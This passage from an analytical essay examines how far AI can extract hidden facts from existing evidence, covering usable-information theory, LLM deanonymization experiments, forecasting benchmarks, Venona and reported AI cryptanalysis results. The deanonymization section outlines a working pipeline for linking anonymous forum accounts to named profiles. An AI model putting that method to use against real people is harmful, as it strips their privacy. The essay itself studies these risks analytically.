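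They needed two days. One participant recognised that the file was a list of 2,095 numbers in a standard computer format. Others noticed that a number was often followed by its own negative, or was half of an earlier one. A participant called harfe then found the rule. The rule starts from three numbers and works along the list, taking the next two numbers, x and y, and adding xy + 1, x − y and y − x to the end. If x or y is above 2 or below −2, it adds half of x instead and moves on by one number. Harfe's program, which had fewer than twenty lines, reproduced the file exactly.

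An ordinary compression program had found only a little of this structure. It reduced the file to 59 per cent of its original size, about 10,000 bytes, while harfe's program is only a few hundred bytes long. Someone who relied on the compression result would have concluded that most of the file was random.

In *alien message contest solution*, the organiser counts the result as a point in favour of intelligence but judges the puzzle a little too easy. The numbers were in a familiar format, and the file contained every step of the process rather than a few measurements of something larger. Intelligence analysts rarely have either advantage. The data also had no errors, and nobody had tampered with them. The organiser adds that he or she could easily have made the task nearly impossible by generating the file with a cryptographic random-number generator.

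The follow-up to *Challenge*, which came soon after, was a harder puzzle. Its file was generated by a program about as short as the first, but this one took nearly ten minutes to run. Its author would have been "shocked if anyone solved this one", and nobody who replied offered a solution. In the first file, each number was a simple function of two earlier ones, so solvers could confirm one piece of the rule at a time. But a short program can also run a long computation that offers no partial successes to guide the search. Solomonoff induction, which has unlimited computing power, would treat both files as simple. For anyone with limited computing power, the second is much harder to work out, and ordinary information theory does not measure that difference.

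### How computation makes information usable

Shannon's mutual information assumes that the analyst can carry out any calculation, however long. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this assumption with a list of the methods that a particular analyst can use. Call the list V. Each method in V turns evidence into a probability for each possible value of the hidden fact. The analyst's remaining uncertainty is

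H_V(X | E) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(X | E) for any method f in V,

where f(X | E) is the probability that the method gives to the true value. H_V(X) is the same quantity when the analyst has no evidence. Usable information is the difference, H_V(X) − H_V(X | E). If V contains every possible method, it equals Shannon's mutual information.

In the earlier shelter example, one leaked document gives the sum of the shelter number and a secret random number, and the other gives the random number. An analyst who can combine the documents can work out the shelter number, but one who can read only one document at a time cannot. If an assistant subtracts the second number from the first and writes the result at the bottom of the first document, both analysts can read the shelter number there.

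| | Mutual information | Usable by an analyst who reads one document at a time | Usable by an analyst who combines documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents as leaked | 5 bits | 0 bits | 5 bits |
| After the subtraction | 5 bits | 5 bits | 5 bits |

The assistant adds no evidence, but it turns documents the first analyst could not use into a complete answer. Decrypting an intercepted message has the same effect, and Xu and colleagues describe such cases as violating the data processing inequality. That is true of usable information, but the theorem concerns mutual information, which stays at five bits throughout the table. If the analyst starts with the correct prior, computation can raise usable information as far as the mutual information, but no further.

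A hider could measure part of this gap. Xu and colleagues prove that a limited number of examples is enough to estimate usable information reliably, provided that the methods in V are not too complex, whereas mutual information is hard to estimate for complicated data. A government could therefore train AI models on its own leaks, such as the published work of its institutes, and test how well they predict its secrets. The result would apply only to those models, because a stronger one might extract more from the same leaks.

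Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, study how much structure a reasoner with limited computing power can learn from data. They consider every program that can predict the data within a fixed running time, and choose the one that minimises

length of the program + average number of bits needed to describe the data with its help.

The first term, called epiplexity, measures the structure that the reasoner can find, and the second measures what still looks random. The division depends on how much time the reasoner has, so the same data can look random to one reasoner and orderly to another. More computing power usually shifts some of the data from the random part to the structured part.

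Their experiments use rows of 64 cells, each either on or off, that change step by step according to a fixed rule. The researchers trained language models to predict a row after 48 steps. With one rule the models soon learned to predict it almost perfectly, and with another they made no progress at all. With a third they kept improving slowly as the researchers gave them more computing power. All three rules are extremely short, and a reasoner with unlimited computing power could have run them. An analyst who sees no pattern in a rival's signals therefore cannot tell whether they are random or follow a pattern that takes too much computing power to find.

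Another of their experiments is closer to the finder's problem, because the model has to work backward from a result to a hidden cause. Finzi and colleagues hid some of the cells in a starting row of 32 and trained a model to predict the row that followed four steps later. To do well, the model had to infer the hidden cells from the first part of the later row. The computing power it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if it were trying every combination. At that rate, hiding ten more cells multiplies the computing power needed by about a thousand. In an easier version, the researchers hid some of the probabilities that governed a sequence of symbols, and the models learned to estimate them from the sequence without that exponential growth. Whether a better reasoner can recover a hidden cause thus depends partly on whether there is a faster method than trying every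 combination.

The program that learned to infer the missing probabilities had to do something the program generating the sequence never did. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a detective novel, whose author can pick the murderer first and then write the clues, while the reader has to work out the murderer from the clues. A government hiding a site is in the author's position. Choosing the site takes no skill in detection, so the government can leave clues that its own officials could not interpret.

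### Social and technological secrets

Computation alone can also reveal consequences of what everyone already knows. Finzi and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Everything it learned followed from the rules, but working it out took an enormous amount of computing. No amount of self-play would have revealed what a particular opponent had prepared for the next day's match, because that does not follow from the rules.

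Pruet and colleagues divide state secrets in a similar way in their paper for OpenAI. They distinguish technological secrets, which a rival can rediscover by thinking, from social secrets, which are facts about the human world, such as a cabinet's war plans. How well a social secret is protected depends on the strength of the security measures around it and on how hard it is to predict what people do.

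Good security does not make people less predictable. Suppose a government is choosing between two plans that outsiders consider equally likely, so their uncertainty is one bit. If an AI learns enough from the leaders' past decisions to give one plan a well-founded probability of 90 per cent, less than half a bit remains, even though nobody has leaked anything about this decision. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told Pruet and colleagues that AI could help enemies find American forces "because we have patterns in the way we do operations". She saw this as both a risk and an opportunity, presumably because rivals have patterns too.

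Predictions from such patterns cannot reveal a choice made by lottery. They also work poorly for decisions that depart from a government's usual behaviour, which are the ones where it most needs to surprise its rival. For example, an AI that reconstructs a typical cabinet meeting very accurately may still miss a meeting at which the ministers changed their minds.

One question Pruet and colleagues leave open is whether AI will shorten the time for which a state can keep a secret. They do not test how much AI can infer. The United States protects some information only briefly, some for 50 or 75 years, and some, including design details of weapons of mass destruction, indefinitely. A secret that must last 75 years has to withstand 75 years of improvements in analysis. A rival may already hold traces of it in archived photographs, technical papers and encrypted messages, and each generation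 of AI may extract more from them.

For this reason, Pruet and colleagues think testing existing models is not enough. Such tests can show that a secret is at risk now, for example if a model can identify the author of an anonymous text, but governments also need a way to anticipate future risks. Pruet and colleagues leave open when revealing a clandestine capability is stabilising and when it is better to keep it secret.

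They add that AI could expose old secrets and create new ones that are harder to detect. Large weapons programs have traditionally needed laboratories, test sites and thousands of staff, all of which leave traces. If AI can make important discoveries inside a small data centre, a rival may see little from outside beyond the building and its electricity use.

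## How much more AI draws from the same evidence

Experiments can partly measure how much human analysts miss in the evidence they have. Researchers give the same evidence to people and AI systems and count how often each finds the right answer. Nearly all the published work concerns civilian questions, such as who wrote an anonymous post, what a photograph shows or who will win an election. AI has made large gains on some of these tasks and still does worse than people on others.

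### Thirty-three bits

Picking out one person among the eight billion alive takes about 33 bits of information, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. A fact that is true of a fraction p of all people supplies log₂(1/p) bits. EFF, a digital rights group, used the 2007 world population to calculate that learning someone lives in Moscow supplies 9.3 bits, and learning they live in postcode 90210, in Beverly Hills, supplies 18.2. A postcode in Louisville, Kentucky, supplied 23.8 bits because only 452 people lived there.

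A few harmless facts can be enough to identify someone. Cook estimates in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* that an American's postcode carries 13.8 bits of information, date of birth 14.9 and sex 1. That makes 29.7 bits, and 29 are enough to give every American a different number. In practice, the three facts single out 87 per cent of Americans, according to a study by Latanya Sweeney cited in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026).

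The figure of 33 bits is easy to misuse. *33 Bits of Nonsense* (2011), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticizes people in privacy debates for citing it to argue that virtually all information identifies someone. Bits add up only when the facts are independent. Learning that someone speaks Russian adds little if you already know they live in Moscow, because they probably do. Even 33 independent bits are not quite enough. Facts that fit one person in 8.6 billion will fit, on average, about one other living person by coincidence, and another ten bits reduce that average to about one in a thousand. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2024) offers a better guide. Its model uses the results of small trials to predict how often a technique will identify people correctly in a large population, and it did far better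 than rules of thumb based on entropy.

An analyst also needs a list of candidates to match the facts against. *Uniquely Me!* (Hayes, 2014) reports an argument by Daniel Barth-Jones of Columbia University that nobody can prove a combination of attributes is unique without a register that lists them for the whole population. Likewise, knowing that a secret plant has a rail spur, two cooling towers and a river nearby helps an analyst only if they can list the sites with those features. The internet already contains something close to such a register for people.

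### The mosaic theory

Secrecy law recognises the same danger in the mosaic theory, which holds that items of information of little or no use alone can be revealing in combination. American agencies use the theory to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public ask for government records. The two leaked documents in the earlier shelter example are an extreme case, since an analyst could find the location only by combining them.

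The FBI once tested the theory on its own files, in a review called Operation Mosaic. The complaint in *Shapiro v. DOJ* quotes a 1982 article by William Webster, then the bureau's director, that describes the test. The FBI reviewed records it had released in the belief that they were safe. It found that a reader could combine innocuous details with records released at another time, or with personal knowledge, and get clues to the identity of FBI sources. The complaint alleges that the bureau ran the test to win support for a law limiting what it had to disclose, so it may have had a motive to find a danger.

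David Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, considers the mosaic theory essentially valid but argues that agencies apply it in ways nobody can falsify, since they can always suppose that some unknown reader holds the missing piece. Judges sometimes accept this. Linhorst (2017), in *FBI Can Withhold Sensitive FOIA Processing Records, DC District Court Rules*, describes a decision that lets the FBI withhold, case by case, the notes its staff make while processing requests, because a skilled requester might piece them together. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, finds the theory uncontroversial as a statement of fact but notes that people usually put it forward as an argument. As suggested earlier, an agency could test part of that argument by checking whether an AI model can work out the secret from the released records.

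### Finding the person behind an account

Lermen and colleagues tested how well AI can assemble such fragments. They collected 987 profiles from LinkedIn, where people post their careers under their own names. Each profile's owner had publicly linked it to an account on the technology forum Hacker News. The researchers used a language model to strip names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts. The AI then had to find each person's account among about 89,000 accounts.

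A language model first summarises what each user's posts reveal about their life. Another program turns each summary into a long list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar lists, and picks the 100 accounts whose lists are closest to that of the LinkedIn profile. A cheap language model then chooses the best match from these 100, or none. A stronger one, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, examines the chosen pair and gives a confidence level. If the confidence is below a threshold, the system gives no answer.

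Raising the threshold makes the system give fewer but more reliable answers. Precision is the share of its answers that are right, and recall is the share of all the people in the test whom it identifies correctly.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older matching method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search for similar summaries | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
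| Search, then reasoning at low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| Search, then reasoning at high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

At 99 per cent precision, the best version identified about 445 of the 987 people and named the wrong account for four or five others. The older method identified one person. It adapts the technique Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

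Picking one account out of 89,000 takes 16.4 bits of information. Fano's inequality gives the minimum information the average profile must contain for a method to reach a given success rate. When the older method had to name an account every time, it was right in 5.1 per cent of cases, which guarantees only about half a bit. The language models were right in 55 per cent, which guarantees about eight bits. The profiles contained those eight bits all along, so a user who had tested their anonymity with the best software of a few years earlier would have wrongly felt safe.

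Better reasoning about the same evidence explains only part of the improvement. The older method could use only a checklist of 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages, while the language models could use anything a user had written. The reasoning step raised recall at 99 per cent precision from 4.4 to 45.1 per cent, but it also introduced a better measure of confidence. The search step had based its confidence on the gap between the best match and the second best. At 90 per cent precision, where the confidence measure matters less, reasoning only doubled the recall.

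The cleanest comparison is between low and high effort, because the same model examines the same pairs but thinks for longer. The extra thinking made no difference to recall at 90 per cent precision, but raised it from 36.0 to 45.1 per cent at 99 per cent precision, so its main benefit was to show which answers could be trusted. A military planner would value that highly, because an attack on hidden missiles requires near certainty about each one.

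Adding more candidate accounts made the task only a little harder. When the number of accounts grew from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90 per cent precision fell from 68 to 55 per cent. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that recall would be about 27 per cent with a hundred million accounts.

### What the misses show

The models did not identify more than half of the people in the LinkedIn test at 99 per cent precision. Either those people's profiles lacked the necessary information or the models failed to extract it. Two other experiments help to distinguish between these explanations.

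In one test, Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 people who discussed films on Reddit and split each person's posts into two halves, one from the main film forum and the other from smaller forums. The system had to match the halves using only opinions about films. When 99 per cent of matches had to be correct, it matched 2.8 per cent of people, while the older method matched none.

Much of this failure probably comes from a lack of evidence. Nearly half of these people had mentioned only one film in both places. Picking one person out of 9,781 takes 13.3 bits of information. If one person in fifty mentions a given film, a shared film supplies 5.6 bits and leaves nearly 200 candidates, and only the wording of their opinions can distinguish them. Recall at 90 per cent precision rose from 3 to 48 per cent as the number of shared films increased from one to ten or more. But high effort doubled recall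 at 99 per cent precision on the same posts, from 1.4 to 2.8 per cent, so some of the information in them had gone unused.

The other experiment split each person's Reddit comments into two halves by date, with a year's gap between them. The system matched about a third of the users at 99 per cent precision. For a fifth of the users, however, the search step left the right candidate off the shortlist of 15, so the reasoning model was never given it. Those misses came from the procedure and don't show that the comments held too little evidence for a match. GPT-5.2 is also several releases behind the models of late 2026. The misses therefore give only an upper limit on how anonymous these users are.

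In all these tests, the right answer was among the candidates. It is harder to determine whether a rival has a secret program at all. Lermen and colleagues estimated that if only one person in 10,000 had a matching account, the system would still find at least 9 per cent of the matches at 90 per cent precision. That requires no more than about one false alarm per million people without a match. The experiment included only 5,000 such people, so it can show that false alarms are rare, but not that they are rare enough to support the estimate. If there were one false alarm per 5,000 people, only about 4 per cent of the system's answers would be right.

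The people in the LinkedIn test had also linked their own accounts, so they were not trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes recall too high. They cite a study in which language models often identified people from Wikipedia text with the names removed, but did poorly on court decisions that officials had anonymised. A weapons program also has professional censors, and it may plant false clues.

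Lermen and colleagues also did not compare the AI with people on these matching tasks. They write that the models use the same signals "that a skilled investigator would recognize", and that the main change is in cost. In a separate experiment, they gave an AI agent web access and descriptions of 338 Hacker News users. It named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and each user cost $1 to $4 to investigate. They estimate that the same work could take a human investigator hours.

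Lower cost could matter to an intelligence agency as much as greater ability. Human analysts miss things partly because nobody has time to compare every report with every other. At the agent's prices, investigating a million people would cost at most $4 million, which is little for a large state. An adversary that has relied on analysts having too much to check would lose that protection, even if the AI noticed nothing a good analyst would miss.

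### Pictures

Current AI models leave much of the evidence in pictures unused. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) showed people and 25 models the same images and videos and asked about things the footage and images implied but did not show, such as the hidden label on a beaker, which could be worked out from the labels on either side. People answered 93.1 per cent of the questions correctly. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6 per cent, and only 6.6 per cent when it answered without seeing the pictures.

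The human score shows that the pictures contain the information, so the models' failures cannot be due to a lack of evidence. Guo and colleagues attribute 53 per cent of the failures to perception, 41 per cent to inferring what the picture leaves out, and only 5 per cent to faulty logic. Image-editing tools and more reasoning helped only modestly. But the size of the gap between humans and models partly reflects the choice of questions. Guo and colleagues kept only 522 of 3,466 draft tasks, and these were all tasks that required no expert knowledge and had an answer every reviewer agreed on.

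*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness with 544 easy questions, built from ones that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than with text and symbols.

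Small error rates matter when targets are rare. Suppose an AI searches 10,000 photographs of forest for a single launcher and wrongly reports a launcher in 3 per cent of the empty ones. It will raise about 300 false alarms, so even if it never misses the real launcher, only about one report in 300 will be correct. Extra reasoning could easily correct mistakes in logic, but it may do little for a model that misperceived the picture.

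AI does better than people on some visual tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 85.6 per cent of questions about whether objects lay within a certain distance, compared with 71.3 per cent for people. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different sets of questions. When asked to imagine a scene after a movement, people also tended to answer as though nothing had moved, leaving evidence unused. Counting remains difficult for AI. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), every model tested failed on 61.8 per cent of the counting problems.

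More inspection doesn't always help either. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models on 161 tasks that involve interpreting scientific images, and let them use tools to examine the images in detail. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored almost the same, 60 per cent to 59 per cent. The best model scored 64 per cent.

These are general-purpose models, and an intelligence agency would also have software trained for particular kinds of imagery. Even so, the results show that in 2026 a model can reason well enough to solve famous problems in mathematics without getting more information from a photograph than a person does.

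### Forecasts from public information

Forecasting tournaments come closer to an analyst's daily work. People and AI systems estimate how likely events are, mostly from public information, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The questions are about future events rather than hidden facts, but the tournaments measure how well a forecaster weighs scattered and conflicting evidence.

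AI has quickly caught up with the best human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people chosen for their outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The leading system, from Cassi AI, writes its own sub-questions, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

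Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared improving AI systems with predictions that superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair, and the institute lists the old baseline as a caveat. A live contest avoids this problem. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the margin was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

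A forecaster can score well in such contests without finding anything new, by copying the prices on prediction markets, where people bet on many of the same questions. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) measured how much information models add to the market price over 25 rounds of ForecastBench. The amount was close to zero and did not rise with model size. In the one round with published human forecasts, superforecasters added at least ten times as much.

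That finding matters for intelligence work because no market publishes the odds that a particular shelter holds a missile. An AI that relies on other people's conclusions will have little to offer on a question nobody else has studied. But copying cannot explain all of the AI systems' success. ForecastBench also has questions without market odds, generated automatically from data such as share prices and records of armed conflict. On these, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters in the institute's preliminary results. The institute thinks language models may have an advantage here because the questions require looking up a lot of data and working out how often things usually happen. An analyst would need the same skill to learn which shelters a missile crew tends to use.

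In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions and says that researchers still need to learn how its performance declines on other kinds. Questions about what an adversary is hiding are probably among the harder ones, if only because the adversary can influence the evidence.

According to a much-repeated claim, superforecasters using public information beat intelligence analysts with classified reports by about 30 per cent. If this is right, good reasoning mattered more than secret evidence on the questions they faced. But a group's accuracy also depends on how the organisers combine its members' forecasts, so one group can beat another without having better analysts. The questions also have to be ones that events will publicly settle, such as who will win an election. Classified reports may be of limited help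 with those questions and still be indispensable for finding a submarine.

The near-equal scores of people and machines could mean that both are close to the limit of what public evidence reveals about the future, or that both are equally far from it. The scores alone are not enough to tell which is true. If later systems do much better than the best people on the same questions, that will show that people had been missing something in that evidence.

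### Old intelligence files

A more direct test would be to give an AI the files that analysts had in some past year and score its estimates against later disclosures. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

Such a test is hard to run fairly because today's models were trained on text that includes the answers. For example, a model asked to assess reports from Cuba in 1962 would have been trained on accounts of the missiles found there. Lermen and colleagues had a milder form of this problem, since their models had probably been trained on data from Hacker News and Reddit. They point out that more reasoning effort raised the scores, which memory alone would not explain, but it is impossible to say how much memory contributed. Researchers could avoid the problem by using secrets that became public only after a model's training ended, or by training a model only on text from before a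 secret was revealed.

The files given to the model would need to include the raw reports and photographs, because a finished assessment contains mainly what its writers noticed. They would also need to include cases in which the suspected weapons did not exist, such as Iraq in 2003. Otherwise a model that always predicted hidden weapons would get a perfect score. Researchers should also compare the model's probabilities with those that analysts gave at the time.

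Even a good test of this kind would cover only secrets that have come out, which may have been easier to infer than those still hidden. A government could test models on its own current secrets, but it would have little reason to publish the results.

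## Secrets that are present in the data but hard to compute

An intelligence file can contain the answer to an analyst's question in a form that nobody can read in time. A cipher is the clearest case because its designer knows exactly how the intercepted text depends on the message. Anyone can therefore calculate how much information the text contains, and separately consider how hard it is to extract.

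### The one-time pad

Claude Shannon showed how to do the first calculation. His memorandum on it circulated among a few cleared researchers in September 1945, according to the textbook chapter *Shannon’s Theory of Secrecy Systems*, and he published the theory in 1949.

The one-time pad is both the simplest and the strongest cipher in the theory. The sender and receiver share a list of random letters at least as long as the message, and they use each letter only once. The sender moves each letter of the message forward in the alphabet by an amount set by the corresponding letter in the list, and the receiver moves it back by the same amount.

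Suppose a finder intercepts five letters and suspects that the message is either NORTH or SOUTH. Exactly one pad would turn NORTH into the intercepted letters, and exactly one would turn SOUTH into them. The two pads are equally likely, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior equals the prior. The same is true of every other five-letter message. Shannon called this perfect secrecy. If M is the message and T is the intercepted text, then for messages of a given length

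I(M; T) = 0.

The encrypted text still reveals the message's length. If the only possible orders are NORTH and EAST, anyone who finds the text can tell which was sent by counting the letters, so a careful sender makes every message the same length. The pad also doesn't hide when or from where a message was sent. A headquarters that suddenly sends fifty messages to a remote forest gives its rival information, even if the rival can't read them.

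Perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as possible messages, because every possible message must remain compatible with the intercepted text, and any one key turns that text into only one message. In practice, a government has to deliver to each embassy as much secret random key material as the embassy will ever send in messages.

### How much text gives a cipher away

A short key can encrypt long messages, but each intercepted letter then reveals something about the key. In a simple substitution cipher, the kind found in newspaper puzzles, the key is a rearrangement of the alphabet in which each letter always stands for another. There are 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 rearrangements, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so identifying the right one takes about 88 bits of information.

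The solver gets those bits from the predictability of English. A letter chosen at random from the alphabet carries 4.7 bits, but a letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5, because the letters before it limit what can come next. The difference, about 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy of the language. A wrong key usually produces gibberish, and redundancy measures how strongly each letter counts against wrong keys. Shannon's unicity distance is the length of text at which only one key should still fit:

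bits in the key / redundancy per letter = 88 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters.

With less text than this, several readings may make sense, and even a better solver cannot choose between them. NORTH and SOUTH each have five different letters, so an intercept of five different letters fits both perfectly. The formula is a rule of thumb, partly because a short message doesn't use the whole alphabet, so it can't reveal the whole key. But Shannon found that it agreed with experience. Solvers nearly always found a single solution with 30 letters, and with 20 they could usually find several.

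A solver who knows the sender well needs fewer letters. If a rival's reports follow a rigid template, so that each letter carries only half a bit of new information, the redundancy rises to 4.2 bits per letter and 21 letters are enough. An AI that had studied thousands of the rival's old reports would have this advantage over a solver who knew only ordinary English.

The same arithmetic explains why the pad is secure. Each letter of intercepted English supplies 3.2 bits about the pad, but each letter of the pad contains 4.7. The shortfall of 1.5 bits per letter equals the information in the message, so the message stays hidden however much text the finder collects. If the sender uses the same stretch of pad for two messages, the finder gets 6.4 bits for every 4.7 bits of pad, so with enough text only one pair of messages will fit.

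### Venona

Soviet intelligence made this mistake during the Second World War. Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*, a history from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes how American code-breakers exploited it. Soviet officials replaced the words of a message with numbers from a codebook, then added more numbers from a one-time pad. As German armies advanced on Moscow, the company that printed the pads produced about 35,000 duplicate pages and sent the copies to widely separated users. Hatch (2022), in *Venona*, notes that this hid the duplication from the users, so they had no way to know that the pads' secrecy was no longer perfect.

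American cable companies had been collecting the messages for the US Army since 1939, but the army made no serious effort to read them until February 1943 because it believed the system was unbreakable. That was true if each pad was used only once, but in October 1943 a team under Lieutenant Richard Hallock found the first signs that some had been used twice. In November 1944 Genevieve Feinstein worked out a much easier way to find the matching messages.

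Finding a match did not guarantee a solution. The text under the pad was itself in code, and codebook numbers are much less predictable than English letters, so the figure of 6.4 bits does not apply. The code-breakers had to invent new statistical methods to remove the pad and then reconstruct the codebook. The linguist Meredith Gardner read the first message in February 1946. A message decrypted that December listed scientists working on the atomic bomb, and later ones exposed Klaus Fuchs and other spies who had passed bomb secrets to Moscow.

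Work continued until October 1980. By then the code-breakers had read about 3,000 of many thousands of messages, often only in part. Success varied greatly by year. An encyclopedia article, doc.surf's *venona project*, gives the share of cables from the Soviet state security service that they read:

| Year of the cables | Share read |
|---|---|
| 1942 | 1.8% |
| 1943 | 15.0% |
| 1944 | 49.0% |
| 1945 | 1.5% |

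A superhuman analyst might be able to read some of the remaining messages. Some shared a key page with another message but were too short to read, or used code numbers too rare for anyone to work out their meaning. A better analyst might recover some of these. But if a message used a truly random page that appeared nowhere else, no future AI will read it from the intercepts, because the text contains nothing about the message except its length. Published accounts do not show how many of the unread messages fall into each group.

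More time helped the Venona code-breakers little after the first decade. Bellovin (2005) reports in *Venona not all decrypted?* that they had made most of their successful decryptions by 1952, with some further help from part of a codebook recovered in 1953. They may have extracted nearly everything the messages contained, or only what their methods could reach. The codebook was new evidence rather than better analysis. New evidence also accounted for some of the progress on code names, which hid the identity of people and places even in a fully decrypted message. President Roosevelt, for example, was KAPITAN, and San Francisco was BABYLON. Analysts identified many of the names from context and outside information, but some appeared only once or twice and remain unknown.

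An AI would probably have helped most with speed. The army left the messages alone for years because it thought the effort would be wasted, but an agency with cheap AI analysts could have looked for duplicate pages anyway. TechRadar's *'What AI mostly brings is persistence'* describes how models from Anthropic and OpenAI have already used this kind of persistence to solve old ciphers that had long puzzled people.

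### Ciphers that rest on difficult mathematics

Governments send too much data to encrypt all of it with one-time pads, so they mostly rely on what Stinson (1995), in *Cryptography*, calls computational security. A cipher is computationally secure if even the best method of breaking it takes more operations than anyone could carry out.

AES, the most widely used cipher in which both sides share a secret key, can use a 128-bit key. A computer normally stores each letter of English in eight bits, but the letter carries only about 1.5 bits of information, which leaves 6.5 bits of redundancy. Dividing 128 by 6.5 gives a unicity distance of about 20 letters, the length beyond which only one key is likely to decrypt the message into readable English. An intercepted paragraph therefore contains all the information needed to identify the key and read the message. But almost none of that information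 is usable by any known method. A machine that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about eleven trillion years to try them all.

A more intelligent analyst threatens this kind of secrecy because it might find a faster method. If every method is slow, a superhuman code-breaker will fail too, but the hider has no sure way to tell whether a fast one exists. Confidence in a cipher comes mainly from experts' failure to break it, and as with the missile shelters, human failure does not show that a better analyst would fail.

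In 2026 AI models began to add to that record and to overturn parts of it. Schneier's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) discusses a benchmark on which models reproduced known attacks and found new ones, including a flaw in one cipher's design and an error in another scheme's published security proof. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents that was intended to withstand quantum computers. The model also improved on known attacks against a deliberately weakened version of AES, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. Neither result affected a system in use.

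*claude ai just cracked post quantum* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the HAWK result took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The model's supervisor gave occasional advice on managing the project but was not a specialist in the relevant mathematics. The attack still takes exponentially longer as the key grows, so it reduces HAWK's margin of safety without removing it. The result also illustrates Pruet and colleagues' point that reasoning models can do many tasks with enough computing power that they cannot do at low effort. A government that tests its ciphers with a cheap, short run could badly overrate their security.

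A larger result followed on November 30. An internal version of Claude found a new way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the standards meant to replace older methods before such computers arrive. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, calls the scale of the attack "galactic". Even against the weakest settings, it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). It would also take more computing than the best attacks already known. The discovery still matters because it shows that the security of these standards would grow much more slowly with size than cryptographers had believed, and because others may improve the attack. Claude found no better attack for ordinary computers. Some of its other results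 strengthened the case for a related family of ciphers with less mathematical structure, so the same kind of AI can also help a hider choose which ciphers to trust.

Two days later the US government disclosed that AI companies had told it of more serious discoveries, which affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to the new standards. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) explained that each company had been testing unreleased models when its researchers discovered, independently of the other company, that some cryptographic methods in use on the internet have weaknesses. These lie in the mathematics behind the methods, and the new standards do not share them. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards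 by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

The companies named no algorithm and published no methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. He advised people to assume that the problem covers anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. Two computers can use these older public-key methods to agree on a secret key before they exchange messages under a cipher such as AES. Someone who recorded the whole exchange and could break the key agreement would have the key and would not need to break AES.

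American agencies added that the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat". That is reassuring for ordinary internet users, but it does not rule out an attack that is too expensive for criminals but worth the money to a state that wants to read a few particular messages. Outsiders cannot tell whether the discoveries make such an attack practical.

The joint statement's most important point for military secrets is that the weaknesses "have always existed". Moving to a new cipher protects only future messages, so a state that has stored a rival's old traffic until a quantum computer can decrypt it may be able to read some of it sooner. Cryptographers had studied the older methods for decades without publishing these weaknesses. People who expect a lot from AI analysts were right on this point, because evidence that looked useless to everyone contained usable information.

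Code-breakers often do not need new mathematics. Before Mythos Preview turned to the algorithms, it had found errors in several major encryption libraries, where programmers had implemented a sound method incorrectly. Such errors can expose a message even if the cipher is unbreakable in practice, much as the duplicate pages exposed messages encrypted with one-time pads, which are unbreakable in principle. A superhuman analyst cannot break a one-time pad that is used correctly, but it could be very good at noticing mistakes in how one is used.

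### One picture from many sensors

Much of the evidence about a rival's forces is not encrypted but is hard to fit together. American commanders have long hoped that computers would do this for them. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that early in the next century it would be possible to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist argues that such hopes keep failing for a reason that more powerful computers will not remove. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) sets out the argument and two replies to it.

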